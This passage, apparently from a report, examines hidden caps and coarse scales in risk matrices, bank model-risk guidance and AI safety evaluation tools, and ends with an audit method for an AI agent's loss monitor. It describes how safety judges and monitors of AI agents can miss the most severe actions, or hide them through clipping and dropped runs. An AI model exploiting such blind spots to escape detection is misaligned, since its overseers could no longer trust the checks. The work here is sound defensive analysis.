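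Scores can also bunch towards the middle of a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that where human ratings differed by one point, the judges' ratings differed by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. A judge like this scores the worst cases closer to the middle, so they may not cross an alert threshold.

A safety judge with high overall agreement can still fail on the most serious cases. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions by severity. Three leading models gave the same grade as a rule-based program more than 85% of the time, and when they erred, they usually graded too high. But all three had the same blind spot at level L6, and the paper keeps the rule-based program to catch chains of escalating actions. If 10 of 1,000 runs are at the worst level and a judge misses all 10 but grades the rest correctly, its agreement is still 99%. Reports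 of a judge's overall agreement should therefore also give its agreement at each level.

### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and harm on the other. People place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets the risk's priority. Many organizations use these grids. A review in JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine, found 68 papers published since 2000 that demonstrated risk matrices and promoted them as a best practice.

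The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, in 2008. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is *range compression*, which means giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

A five-by-five matrix might score a risk by multiplying its likelihood class number by its harm class number. The likelihood classes are below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and 50% or more, and a value on a boundary goes into the higher class. The harm classes are no deaths, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more.

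| Risk | Likelihood class | Harm class | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1,000 deaths | 4 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 10% chance of 100 deaths | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 1% chance of 1 billion deaths | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 million |

The 10% chance of 1,000 deaths scores higher than the 1% chance of a billion, although its expected death toll is 100,000 times smaller. Even a 10% chance of 100 deaths scores higher. If the harm classes had continued in factors of ten, a billion deaths would be in class 11 and the 1% chance would score 33.

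Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking if likelihood falls as harm rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this inverse relationship is quite common. It is also typical of AI agents, which make formatting errors far more often than they delete databases.

Suppose a risk matrix measures likelihood and harm from 0 to 1 and splits each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Suppose also that the two values always add up to 0.75. A low risk with both values at 0.375 has an expected loss of 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.141, and no low risk has an expected loss below 0.125. A medium risk with values of 0.1 and 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.065, and no medium risk reaches 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every medium risk above every low one, even though every medium risk has a smaller expected loss.

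Cox proposed a minimum standard called weak consistency, which requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. This rules out red cells in the lowest likelihood class. That class includes probabilities close to zero, so every cell in it contains some risks that are smaller than some of the risks in a green cell.

An open harm class creates the opposite problem. In the example matrix, a 0.05% chance of a billion deaths is in the lowest likelihood class but has an expected toll of 500,000 deaths. A 50% chance of 1,000 deaths, which any designer would colour red, has an expected toll of 500. The cell for the least likely and most harmful events therefore can't be green either, so it has to be an intermediate colour, even though it covers everything from negligible risks to some of the largest. Many scenarios for an AI catastrophe belong in that cell.

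The JPT review also lists centering bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, which would make even a well-designed top class less useful. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods.

### Harm classes in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities call for extra safeguards. Two influential frameworks define harm with a minimum but no maximum. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

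OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it opens up new ones. Neither level depends on how many people could die. An accident that kills 5,000 people and a pandemic that kills 5 billion both count as severe harm.

A harm class with no upper limit works well as a trigger for safeguards. If a developer would apply its strongest safeguards to prevent 5,000 deaths, it doesn't need to know whether the toll could be higher. But the size matters when the developer decides how much risk to accept. A developer that accepts a 0.1% chance of severe harm could be accepting 5 expected deaths if the harm is 5,000 deaths, or 5 million if it is 5 billion.

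### The case for coarse scales

People who use coarse scales know that the scales lose detail, and they have reasons to accept the loss. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges many limitations of risk matrices but values them because they produce timely results in workshops and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot's argument is convincing for a team that has to sort 200 risks in an afternoon, most of them small. It doesn't justify using the matrix score to decide between the few risks in the top class, which the team could discuss separately.

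Coarse scales can also improve agreement. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how AI models use stored memories, tried scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judge models. The judges agreed most often on the 5-point scale, and gave identical scores only 13.3% of the time on the 10-point scale. Part of this advantage comes from chance, because three judges picking at random would all agree 4% of the time with five options and 1% with ten. A scale with one option would produce perfect agreement but no information. Still, the 13.3% figure shows that the 10-point scale required finer distinctions than the judges could make reliably.

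The strongest argument for coarse scales is that readers can mistake exact numbers for knowledge that nobody has. Nobody can measure a 1% chance of a billion deaths. If the true chance is 0.001%, the expected death toll falls from 10 million to 10,000, so a ranking by expected deaths depends heavily on a guess. Krisper's fully quantitative methods would still need that guess.

Uncertainty is a reason to make classes wide, but not to stop them at 1,000 deaths. Seven very coarse classes, each covering a factor of ten, would span from 1,000 deaths to 10 billion, which is more than the world's population. A team that doesn't want six extra rows can keep its five-by-five matrix and write a rough size, such as "thousands" or "billions", next to each risk in the top class.

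## What bank guidance on model risk asks for

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, what a trade is worth and how much capital to set aside for losses. *Model risk* is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. US regulators have had guidance on managing this risk since 2011. They wrote the guidance with loans and trades in mind, but much of it applies directly to fixed limits in AI safety tools.

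The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017 with technical changes. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives two main sources of model risk. A model can contain errors, including those that come from "shortcuts, simplifications, or approximations", or people can use a sound model in conditions it wasn't designed for. A fixed limit can start as a harmless shortcut and become a serious error when conditions change. For example, a $10 cap on the recorded size of a refund mistake does little damage while an AI agent handles $5 refunds, but a lot once the agent can approve $5,000 payments.

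### What the 2011 text covered

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. A model's input component delivers data and assumptions, its processing component turns them into estimates, and its reporting component turns the estimates into information managers can use. Banks should validate all three components. Fixed limits occur in every component. Interactive Brokers' price feed rejected negative prices at the input, JPMorgan's spreadsheet halved rates of change during processing, and a dashboard whose percentiles stop at 100 distorts the report.

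Under the guidance, developers should test a model in a variety of market conditions, including some "outside the range of ordinary expectations". Its next sentence is the most relevant to hidden limits: "Extreme values for inputs should be evaluated to identify any boundaries of model effectiveness."

A test like this would have exposed the flaw in Interactive Brokers' margin rule. At an oil price of minus $37.63, the formula gives a required margin of minus $37,630, which is absurd. But the tester would have had to enter the price directly into the formula, because the price feed would have rejected it if it had been entered at the start of the chain. SR 11-7 covers both cases, since it calls for tests of a model's components as well as its overall functioning.

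The FDIC guidance also warns that a high percentile of a model's distribution may not be a cautious estimate if the distribution itself is wrong. For example, for the expert who gave a 5% chance that a cyberattack would cost more than $100 million, the 99th percentile is about $260 million. If a form has turned the $100 million into a maximum, even the highest value in the model is less than half of the expert's 99th percentile.

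### Sensitivity tests and the approach of known limits

A sensitivity test changes a model's inputs slightly and checks that the outputs change by about as much as expected. The FDIC warns that an unexpectedly large change can mean that the model is unstable. Clipping can instead make the change too small. Suppose a tool caps recorded costs at $10. If a tester raises a $5 mistake by 10%, the recorded cost also rises by 10%, but if the tester raises a $400 mistake by 10%, the recorded cost stays at $10. Someone looking only for instability would conclude that the tool is very stable. Testers therefore need to look for outputs that don't change when they should, and to start from extreme values as well as ordinary ones.

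SR 11-7 recommends stress tests with extreme values to help establish the range of inputs in which a model works. If the model proves unreliable in some conditions, managers should consider changing it, relying on it less, restricting its use or developing another approach.

After a bank finds a limit, it should keep watching it. Where a model works well only for certain inputs or market conditions, the bank should monitor for situations in which these constraints are "approached or exceeded". The word "approached" is important because replacing a model takes time. If a measured quantity doubles every *D* months and the warning comes at a fraction *f* of the limit, the notice is

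*D* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and its old task suite became unreliable above 16 hours. A warning at 8 hours would leave about 3.6 months to build longer tasks, and a warning at 4 hours would leave about 7.2 months. Such warnings work only for quantities that change fairly steadily. CME Clearing had set price thresholds for switching its option formula, much as the guidance recommends, but oil fell past them and below zero in a single trading day.

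Banks should also record overrides, which are cases where people ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. According to the FDIC, a high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision. Clipping is in effect an automatic override, so a high rate of clipped values should raise the same suspicion. SR 11-7 doesn't include this comparison, because it defines overrides as decisions by expert users.

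Finally, under the guidance, banks should compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes, which is called outcomes analysis. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. If a bank's losses should exceed its value at risk (VaR) on one trading day in 20, the bank would expect 12 or 13 such days in a year of 250 trading days. Counting these days doesn't show how large the losses were, so the FDIC also recommends checking the losses against other percentiles and looking for clusters of these days.

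### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving the model. They also need the technical skill to find faults and the authority to make others fix them.

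Competence alone did little good in two of the finance cases. JPMorgan's reviewers saw problems in the VaR model, but nobody acted on their advice to automate it. At AXA Rosenberg, a senior official overruled the employee who wanted to fix the scaling error.

SR 11-7 was already in force when JPMorgan made its losses in 2012, and it described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk". JPMorgan had a review group, as the guidance recommended, and still used the faulty model. The case shows that a bank can have the recommended structure without effective challenge, though it can't show how many other losses the guidance prevented.

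The FDIC also cautions banks against relying on complaints from a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. AI developers have the same bias when a model scores low on a test of dangerous abilities.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

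The new text omits the sentence on extreme input values, and its passages on testing and validation don't mention sensitivity analysis or stress tests. Their examples of testing are trials on data from outside the development sample or from other periods, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and checks on data quality. Banks should still assess known limitations over time, but the text no longer includes the instruction to watch for limits being approached.

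The current guidance keeps some of the old protections. Outcomes analysis can include "outlier analysis", and banks should still consider whether several models share an assumption, as Interactive Brokers' price feed and margin rule did. The guidance also keeps effective challenge, though it now requires expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that doesn't follow it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", which a bank would hesitate to ignore.

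There is a reasonable case for the change. The agencies wanted banks to match their effort to the risk, and a long list of recommended tests can turn into a checklist that staff apply even to trivial models. A footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new text, suggests this problem had already come up, because the OCC had to clarify in 2025 that its guidance didn't require small community banks to validate their models every year.

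SR 26-2 doesn't stop banks from testing extreme inputs, but a validator who wants to delay a profitable model for such a test can no longer cite a sentence from the regulator in support. The omission therefore gives validators less influence, and their lack of influence was already the weak point at JPMorgan.

### Does a clipping rule count as part of a model?

SR 26-2 also defines a model more narrowly. The method must now be "complex", and it must apply statistical, economic or financial theories, since mathematical ones no longer count. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use.

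The 2011 guidance covered every component of a model, including those that deliver data and report results. It therefore covered a cap used in a model, even though a cap alone isn't a model because it applies no theory and estimates nothing. Banks also had to verify that a model's input data were accurate and complete, which they aren't if a feed has removed the extremes.

The 2026 text is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, a rule that replaces every cost above $10 with $10 is deterministic software without a statistical theory, so the guidance doesn't cover it. On a broader reading, the exclusion applies only to whole programs with no theory behind them, and a cap inside a statistical model is one of the "key modeling choices" that validators should assess. The broader reading makes more sense for such a cap, because under the narrow one a bank could divide almost any model into simple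 steps and exclude them one at a time. JPMorgan's error was simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet was part of a VaR model that was clearly based on statistical theory.

The answer is less clear when the limit is in separate software, partly because SR 26-2 no longer describes the three components.

| Where the limit is | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a statistical model, such as a floor on probabilities | Covered | Covered, on the broader reading |
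| In a data feed that supplies the model | Covered as input | Doubtful |
| In a dashboard that shows the estimates | Covered as reporting | Doubtful |
| In a rule with no model behind it, such as an alert at $500 an hour | Doubtful | Excluded |

On the narrow reading, a bank could move a cap from the model's code to the data feed, get the same numbers, and no longer treat the cap as part of the model. Input quality still affects a model's risk under SR 26-2, so a careful validator would ask what the feed removes, but a less careful one could reasonably think someone else was responsible for the feed.

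The UK guidance deals with this more directly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. In it, the regulator asks firms to apply the relevant principles to complex deterministic methods that aren't models, such as decision rules and algorithms, when these have a material bearing on business decisions. A single cap is hardly complex, but a price feed with dozens of checks, or an evaluation harness with its own budgets, retries and answer parsers, could well be. The UK approach also has the advantage of being based on a method's bearing on decisions, which doesn't change when a limit is moved from one program to another.

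### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 covers traditional models and simpler forms of AI, but it excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. The agencies left these out because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed this narrow scope on 1 May and called for an assessment of whether the Fed's AI guidance was "fit for the future".

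Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report which expects that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely "for material financial decisions". But the report also warns that methods for validating advanced AI are still evolving.

In April the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. They apparently hadn't done so by early December, since the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

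The list does include a framework for bank examiners from 4 November, in which the OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system more by the possible consequences of failure, its authority and how closely people oversee it than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

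This is a better way to decide which fixed limits deserve attention than the definition in SR 26-2, which excludes simple rules however much depends on them. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because software outside the model guidance still falls under a bank's other controls. But the framework comes closer to the old concern with extremes. It suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm", according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no requirements for banks, so this monitoring is optional too.

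### How far the guidance transfers to AI laboratories

Bank regulators didn't think their principles were ready for generative AI and excluded it, but the principles are still relevant to the tools that test AI systems, which are mostly ordinary software and statistics. METR's time horizon comes from a logistic curve, the kind of model that SR 11-7 describes. The data for that curve comes from an evaluation harness, which is rule-based software. A cap on the length of answers is also a conventional setting, even if the model under test is novel.

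Back-testing transfers much less well to AI safety. A bank gets a new result for its VaR model every trading day, while an AI laboratory that estimates the chance of a catastrophe may never get one. Suppose one model puts the chance at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, under the first estimate and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, under the second. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.09.

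Tests before release can supply more data, but a developer needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A clean record is not evidence of a low failure rate if the test harness drops failed runs, because it would then report no failures however often the agent failed.

For forecasts that take years to check, SR 11-7 advises banks to add early-warning measures and shorter-term comparisons, but not to treat them as substitutes for a full back-test. An AI laboratory could estimate a model's success rate at a budget of 50 million tokens from its results at 10 million, then run the larger test to see how far off the estimate was. This would test the extrapolation method, but not the forecast of a catastrophe.

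When a bank can't validate a model before using it, for example because data are scarce, it should record that fact, tell senior managers and other users, and limit the damage with other controls. This is probably the most useful rule for AI laboratories, since they can follow it without past disasters to learn from. METR took the first step, recording the problem, when it warned about measurements above 16 hours. A laboratory that relied on those measurements would also need to tell the people who approve releases, and might restrict access to the model until better tests existed.

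The FDIC mentions that banks can hold extra capital against losses from faulty models. AI laboratories have no equivalent safeguard, because money held in reserve can't undo the release of a model that helps someone make a weapon. SR 26-2 is especially awkward to apply to AI because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition, which refers to adverse consequences in general, fits AI better.

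Independent review is possible but less developed for AI models than for banks. Large banks have permanent validation staff whose work supervisors can examine. AI developers often test their own models or invite outsiders to test them on agreed terms. METR has the competence for effective challenge, but Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Claude Mythos 5.2 assessment, and METR's influence over a release depends on the developer.

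AI evaluations can also become outdated within the year that SR 11-7 recommends as the longest gap between model reviews. At METR's current trend, test tasks that are comfortably long at one annual review could be far too short by the next. Between August and October 2026, UK AISI changed how Inspect handled several kinds of failure. It makes more sense to review AI evaluations when a new model or a new version of the harness arrives.

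Many banks buy models from vendors and can't see the code, so the FDIC advises them to rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models. AI laboratories have an advantage over these banks because Inspect is open source, and anyone who uses it can look up its limits.

### What AI evaluation guidance adds

NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from January 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators quantify statistical uncertainty, share details of how they ran the test and qualify their claims accordingly. This is useful, but a statistical margin of error doesn't include the effect of a fixed limit. In the earlier example of 200 attempts to break into a server, the unfinished runs could have raised the success rate by twice the margin of error.

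The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with computing budgets. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, who commit to bringing out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and to giving evaluators enough computing power for long and repeated runs. A 10-million-token limit would be hard to justify under these commitments if attackers could use 50 million.

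Developers also commit to a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities. In UK AISI's example, a model succeeds in about 17% of hacking tasks at 10 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the developer's threshold is 20% and attackers can use 50 million tokens, a margin of 3 percentage points at 10 million tokens would be far too small. A margin of 13 points would cover the difference between the two results, but only someone who had run the test at 50 million tokens would know that.

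The code also asks developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These show what ordinary runs look like and could expose a common fault, such as a parser that rejects half the answers, but they would probably miss a rare one. If 10 of 1,000 runs hit a limit, there is about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that five random samples include none of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must also provide particular runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. However, they can provide such a run only if the harness has kept it and someone has noticed it.

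## How to audit a tool for hidden limits

The 2011 bank guidance called for tests with extreme values, but testers can't target a limit they don't know about, so an audit should begin by finding the limits. The seven steps below borrow from software testing, astronomy and statistics, where similar work has been done for decades. Combining the steps and applying them to AI safety tools is this report's proposal. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

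| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every bound | Testers look for boundaries, and evaluators record settings | A register with a reason and an owner for each bound |
| 2. Plant extreme records | Astronomers add simulated signals to their data | The same test for AI harnesses and monitors |
| 3. Count how often values reach each bound | Some harnesses log which limit ended a run | An alert when the rate rises |
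| 4. Recompute the result with each bound moved | Sensitivity analysis | Moving bounds on the same value together |
| 5. Keep raw values and report "at least" | Statistics for censored data | "At least" figures on dashboards |
| 6. Ask an outsider what the tool can't show | Independent review in banks | The question itself |
| 7. Decide what reopens a bound | Regular reviews of bank models | A list of events for each bound |

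Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. A monitor records how much the agent's mistakes cost in each session, and managers see the losses on a dashboard.

### 1. List every bound

In boundary-value analysis, testers divide a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then test values at the edges of each group. They would test a rule that rejects losses above $100,000 with $99,999.99, $100,000 and $100,000.01. This requires someone to know the rule, but hidden limits are usually in programs whose specification is incomplete or doesn't exist. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) points out that the technique typically depends on human analysis, and proposes ways to explore such programs.

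*Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) describes a search that works without reading the code, by looking for pairs of similar inputs with very different outputs. Such a search should find the rule above, because the program accepts $99,999 and rejects $100,001. It could easily miss a clip at $10,000, because inputs of $9,999 and $10,001 give nearly the same output. An auditor can find a clip by looking for an output that doesn't change when it should, as in a sensitivity test.

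Searching code and configuration files for words such as "min", "max", "clip", "limit" and "timeout" turns up many bounds, but others are in library defaults and chart settings. A prompt that tells a judge model to list the five most serious problems also sets a bound, which a search for "max" won't find. Database types are easy to overlook too. A common type for whole numbers stops at 2,147,483,647, so a monitor that uses it to store money in hundredths of a cent, because single tokens cost so little, can't store a loss above $214,748.36.

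For evaluation runs, the log is a better source than the settings file because an operator can change a limit while Inspect is running. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log keeps each run's final limits and records who changed a setting and when, though giving a reason is optional. The log's short summary of each run cuts long text in some fields to about 1,000 characters, so anyone who searches only the summaries can miss a warning later in the text.

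The register for the invoice monitor might look like this.

| Bound | Value | Set in | Reason | Owner | Last reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | 30 minutes | Configuration file | Stuck agents waste money | Platform team | March 2026 |
| Accepted loss | $0 to $100,000 | Input check | A currency bug once produced losses in the billions | Data team | June 2025 |
| Stored loss | $214,748.36 | Database column type | Unknown | Nobody | Never |
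| Loss used in statistics | $10,000 | Statistics code | Single losses made the weekly average jump | Left the company | May 2024 |
| Alert threshold | $50,000 | Monitor settings | The finance department asked for it | Safety team | January 2026 |
| Chart axis | $0 to $5,000 | Dashboard | Most losses are below $500 | Data team | June 2025 |

One fault is visible in the register before anyone runs a test. The statistics code clips losses to $10,000 before the alert checks them, so no loss can reach the alert's $50,000 threshold. Different teams chose the two settings, and each looks reasonable on its own.

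### 2. Send extreme records through the whole pipeline

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors into a system to see how it responds. An auditor looking for hidden limits needs to plant extreme but valid records instead, then check where the pipeline loses them.

NASA's Kepler space telescope found planets from the slight dimming of a star as a planet crossed it. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (Christiansen, 2013) tested the processing of Kepler's data by adding simulated crossings to the raw pixels from 89 days of observations. Most of the damage to these signals occurred in two steps, the handling of data from around the times when the telescope changed direction and the removal of regular fluctuations. Without the simulated crossings, astronomers would have known only that some planets might be missing.

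*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that the software later recovered 45,281 of 146,295 simulated planets, or 31%. The researchers deliberately made many signals too weak to detect, because they wanted to see where detection starts to fail. The result therefore doesn't mean that the software missed 69% of real planets. Auditors should likewise plant values just below and just above each bound, as well as enormous ones.

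Where the test records enter the system also matters. LIGO, a US project that measures gravitational waves, can simulate a signal by moving the mirrors in its detectors. *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* explains that this tests both the instrument's calibration and the analysis, whereas adding a signal in software is practical for large numbers of tests but covers only the analysis. The equivalent for the invoice monitor is to have an agent make an expensive mistake in an isolated copy of the payment system. Typing a record straight into the database is easier, but it bypasses the input check.

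Planted records need labels so that nobody mistakes them for real losses. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports that LIGO's public data files mark every second that contains a known planted signal, so users can leave those seconds out or study them. In a software pipeline, keeping the list of planted records separate from the data is safer, because a program might skip any record marked "test".

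### The ten-record audit

The auditor of the invoice monitor plants ten losses: $2,000, $6,000, $9,000, $20,000, $45,000, $70,000, $80,000, $150,000, $400,000 and $3 million. The $70,000 loss occurs in a session that reaches the 30-minute limit. A record survives a stage if its correct amount is still there afterwards.

| Stage | What the bound does | Amounts lost | Records left | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
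| Collector | Sends no record if a session times out | $70,000 | 9 | Send a record marked "time limit" |
| Input check | Rejects losses above $100,000 | $150,000, $400,000, $3 million | 6 | Quarantine them |
| Database | Can't store more than $214,748.36 | None so far | 6 | Use a larger number type |
| Statistics | Clips losses at $10,000 | $20,000, $45,000, $80,000 | 3 | Store the raw amount as well |
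| Dashboard | Ends the axis at $5,000 | $6,000, $9,000 | 1 | List the ten largest losses beside the chart |

Managers can see the correct amount for only one loss, the $2,000 one. The ten losses total $3,782,000, but the monitor's total is $47,000, about 1.2% of the actual amount.

The database seems harmless only because the input check has already removed the two losses too large for it. If the team quarantines large losses instead of rejecting them, the $400,000 and $3 million records reach the database and fail there. The auditor therefore has to send the records through again after each fix.

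The dashboard alone is also a poor guide to progress. If the team repairs the stages from the collector onwards, the dashboard still shows one correct amount until the last repair. If the team works backwards from the dashboard, the number of correct amounts rises from 1 to 3, then to 6, stays at 6 after the database repair, and then rises to 9 and finally 10. Checking the output of every stage avoids this problem.

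In a larger system, tracing one record can be difficult. Database researchers have developed "why-not" queries, which explain why an expected record is missing from a result. *PUG* (2018) lists every rule that could have produced the record and failed. This only works if the rules are available, and many pipelines contain steps that nobody can inspect. *PROBER* (2010) is designed for those pipelines. It looks for the smallest set of inputs that accounts for an output, so that a person has fewer records to check.

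Ten records are enough to find limits that always act the same way, but too few to reliably find intermittent faults. If a stage loses a fifth of extreme records at random, all ten will pass through intact about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Property-based testing can produce far more test values. The tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. Three rules would suit the invoice monitor:

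- Two different losses never end up as the same stored amount unless the record has a flag.
- A larger loss never gives a smaller stored amount.
- The number of records that enter a stage equals the number that leave it plus the number rejected or quarantined.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write such tests for 100 popular Python packages. In one package, the agent tested whether a function gave different outputs for different inputs, much like the first rule above, and found that it gave the same output for every list. The agent also found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has none.

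Running several different testers is worthwhile because even good ones miss things. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), which hides bugs in 40 Python libraries, the best AI agent found 83% of the bugs, while the 16 combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%. No single model was best on the hardest bugs.

### Testing people as well as software

A planted record can reach the dashboard without anyone acting on it. LIGO and its European partner Virgo tested this with "blind injections", planting signals without telling the analysts when, or even whether, they had done so. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) says the injections were meant to test decision processes as well as data analysis.

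One planted signal imitated two dense objects spiralling into each other. Earthquakes near Sumatra happened to be shaking the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, at the time, so a data-quality rule excluded that period, including the planted signal, from the main list of events. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes how the analysts recovered it from a separate list they kept to catch signals in excluded periods. The signal was stronger than any chance event they would expect in 14 years.

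This is good evidence for keeping excluded data, but weaker evidence that analysts will follow up on it. The organizers revealed the planted signals before the analysts had looked through the second list. According to the paper, the team would likely have pursued the event anyway, but the exercise couldn't confirm that.

A company could run a similar drill by planting a fake $3 million loss on an ordinary workday and timing how long someone takes to pause the agent. One senior person should know about the drill so they can stop anyone from calling the bank or reporting the loss to regulators.

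### 3. Count how often values reach each bound

The audit shows what a bound would do to an extreme record. Counting how often that happens in real use requires code that logs each change it makes to a value, as this Python function does.

```python
import logging
import math

def clip(value, upper, name):
    if math.isnan(value):
        raise ValueError(f"{name}: value is missing")
    at_bound = value > upper
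    if at_bound:
        logging.warning("%s: %s is above %s", name, value, upper)
    return {"raw": value, "used": min(value, upper), "at_bound": at_bound}
```

For a loss of $45,000 and a bound of $10,000, the function writes a warning and returns the raw amount, the clipped amount and a flag. It checks for missing values because the usual one-line clip in Python, `min(10000, value)`, returns 10,000 when the value is "not a number", which turns a missing reading into a large loss.

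Inspect's logs record which limit ended each run, according to UK AISI, so counting those limits takes one query. Searching the text of transcripts is less reliable. Dubois and colleagues tried to count refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways. Counting runs that came close to a message limit would give earlier warning than counting runs that reached it. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading these runs, since they could point to problems with the tools or the task.

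The categories for failed runs should separate causes that need different repairs. *UniACE* (2026) has a model sort failed runs into six categories, with separate ones for unreadable output, time limits and step limits. But its "context overflow" category covers both conversations that are too long for the model, which need shortening, and providers' limits on token use over time, which require waiting.

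It also helps to know whether hitting a limit changed the outcome. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) grades failures of tools and outside services from 0 to 3. A run gets a 2 if the agent worked around the failure and a 3 if the agent failed because of it. The same scale would work for limits.

An alert on the rate of records reaching a bound should allow for chance variation. Suppose 20 of a monitor's 20,000 daily records normally reach a bound. If they do so independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5. An alert set at 34 records a day would then go off by chance about once a year. If the true rate doubled, the alert would have about an 85% chance of going off on the first day. The threshold should rise as traffic grows.

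Zero recorded hits don't prove that a limit is harmless. The invoice monitor's database limit would show zero hits for years because the input check removes the large losses first.

### 4. Recompute the result with each bound moved

A bound that values often reach may still make no difference to a decision. To find out, an auditor can loosen and tighten the bound and see how much the main result changes. If the ten planted losses had been real and had all occurred in one week, the monitor would have reported these weekly totals with different bounds.

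| Change | Weekly total |
|---|---|
| None | $47,000 |
| Halve the clip to $5,000 | $27,000 |
| Double the clip to $20,000 | $77,000 |
| Double the input check to $200,000 | $57,000 |
| Remove the clip | $162,000 |
| Remove the clip and double the input check | $312,000 |

Removing the clip adds $115,000 and doubling the input check adds $10,000, but doing both adds $265,000, because the clip hides most of what the wider check lets in. Testing bounds one at a time can therefore understate their combined effect. A tool with 40 bounds has 780 pairs, too many to test by hand, but only bounds that act on the same value are likely to interact like this.

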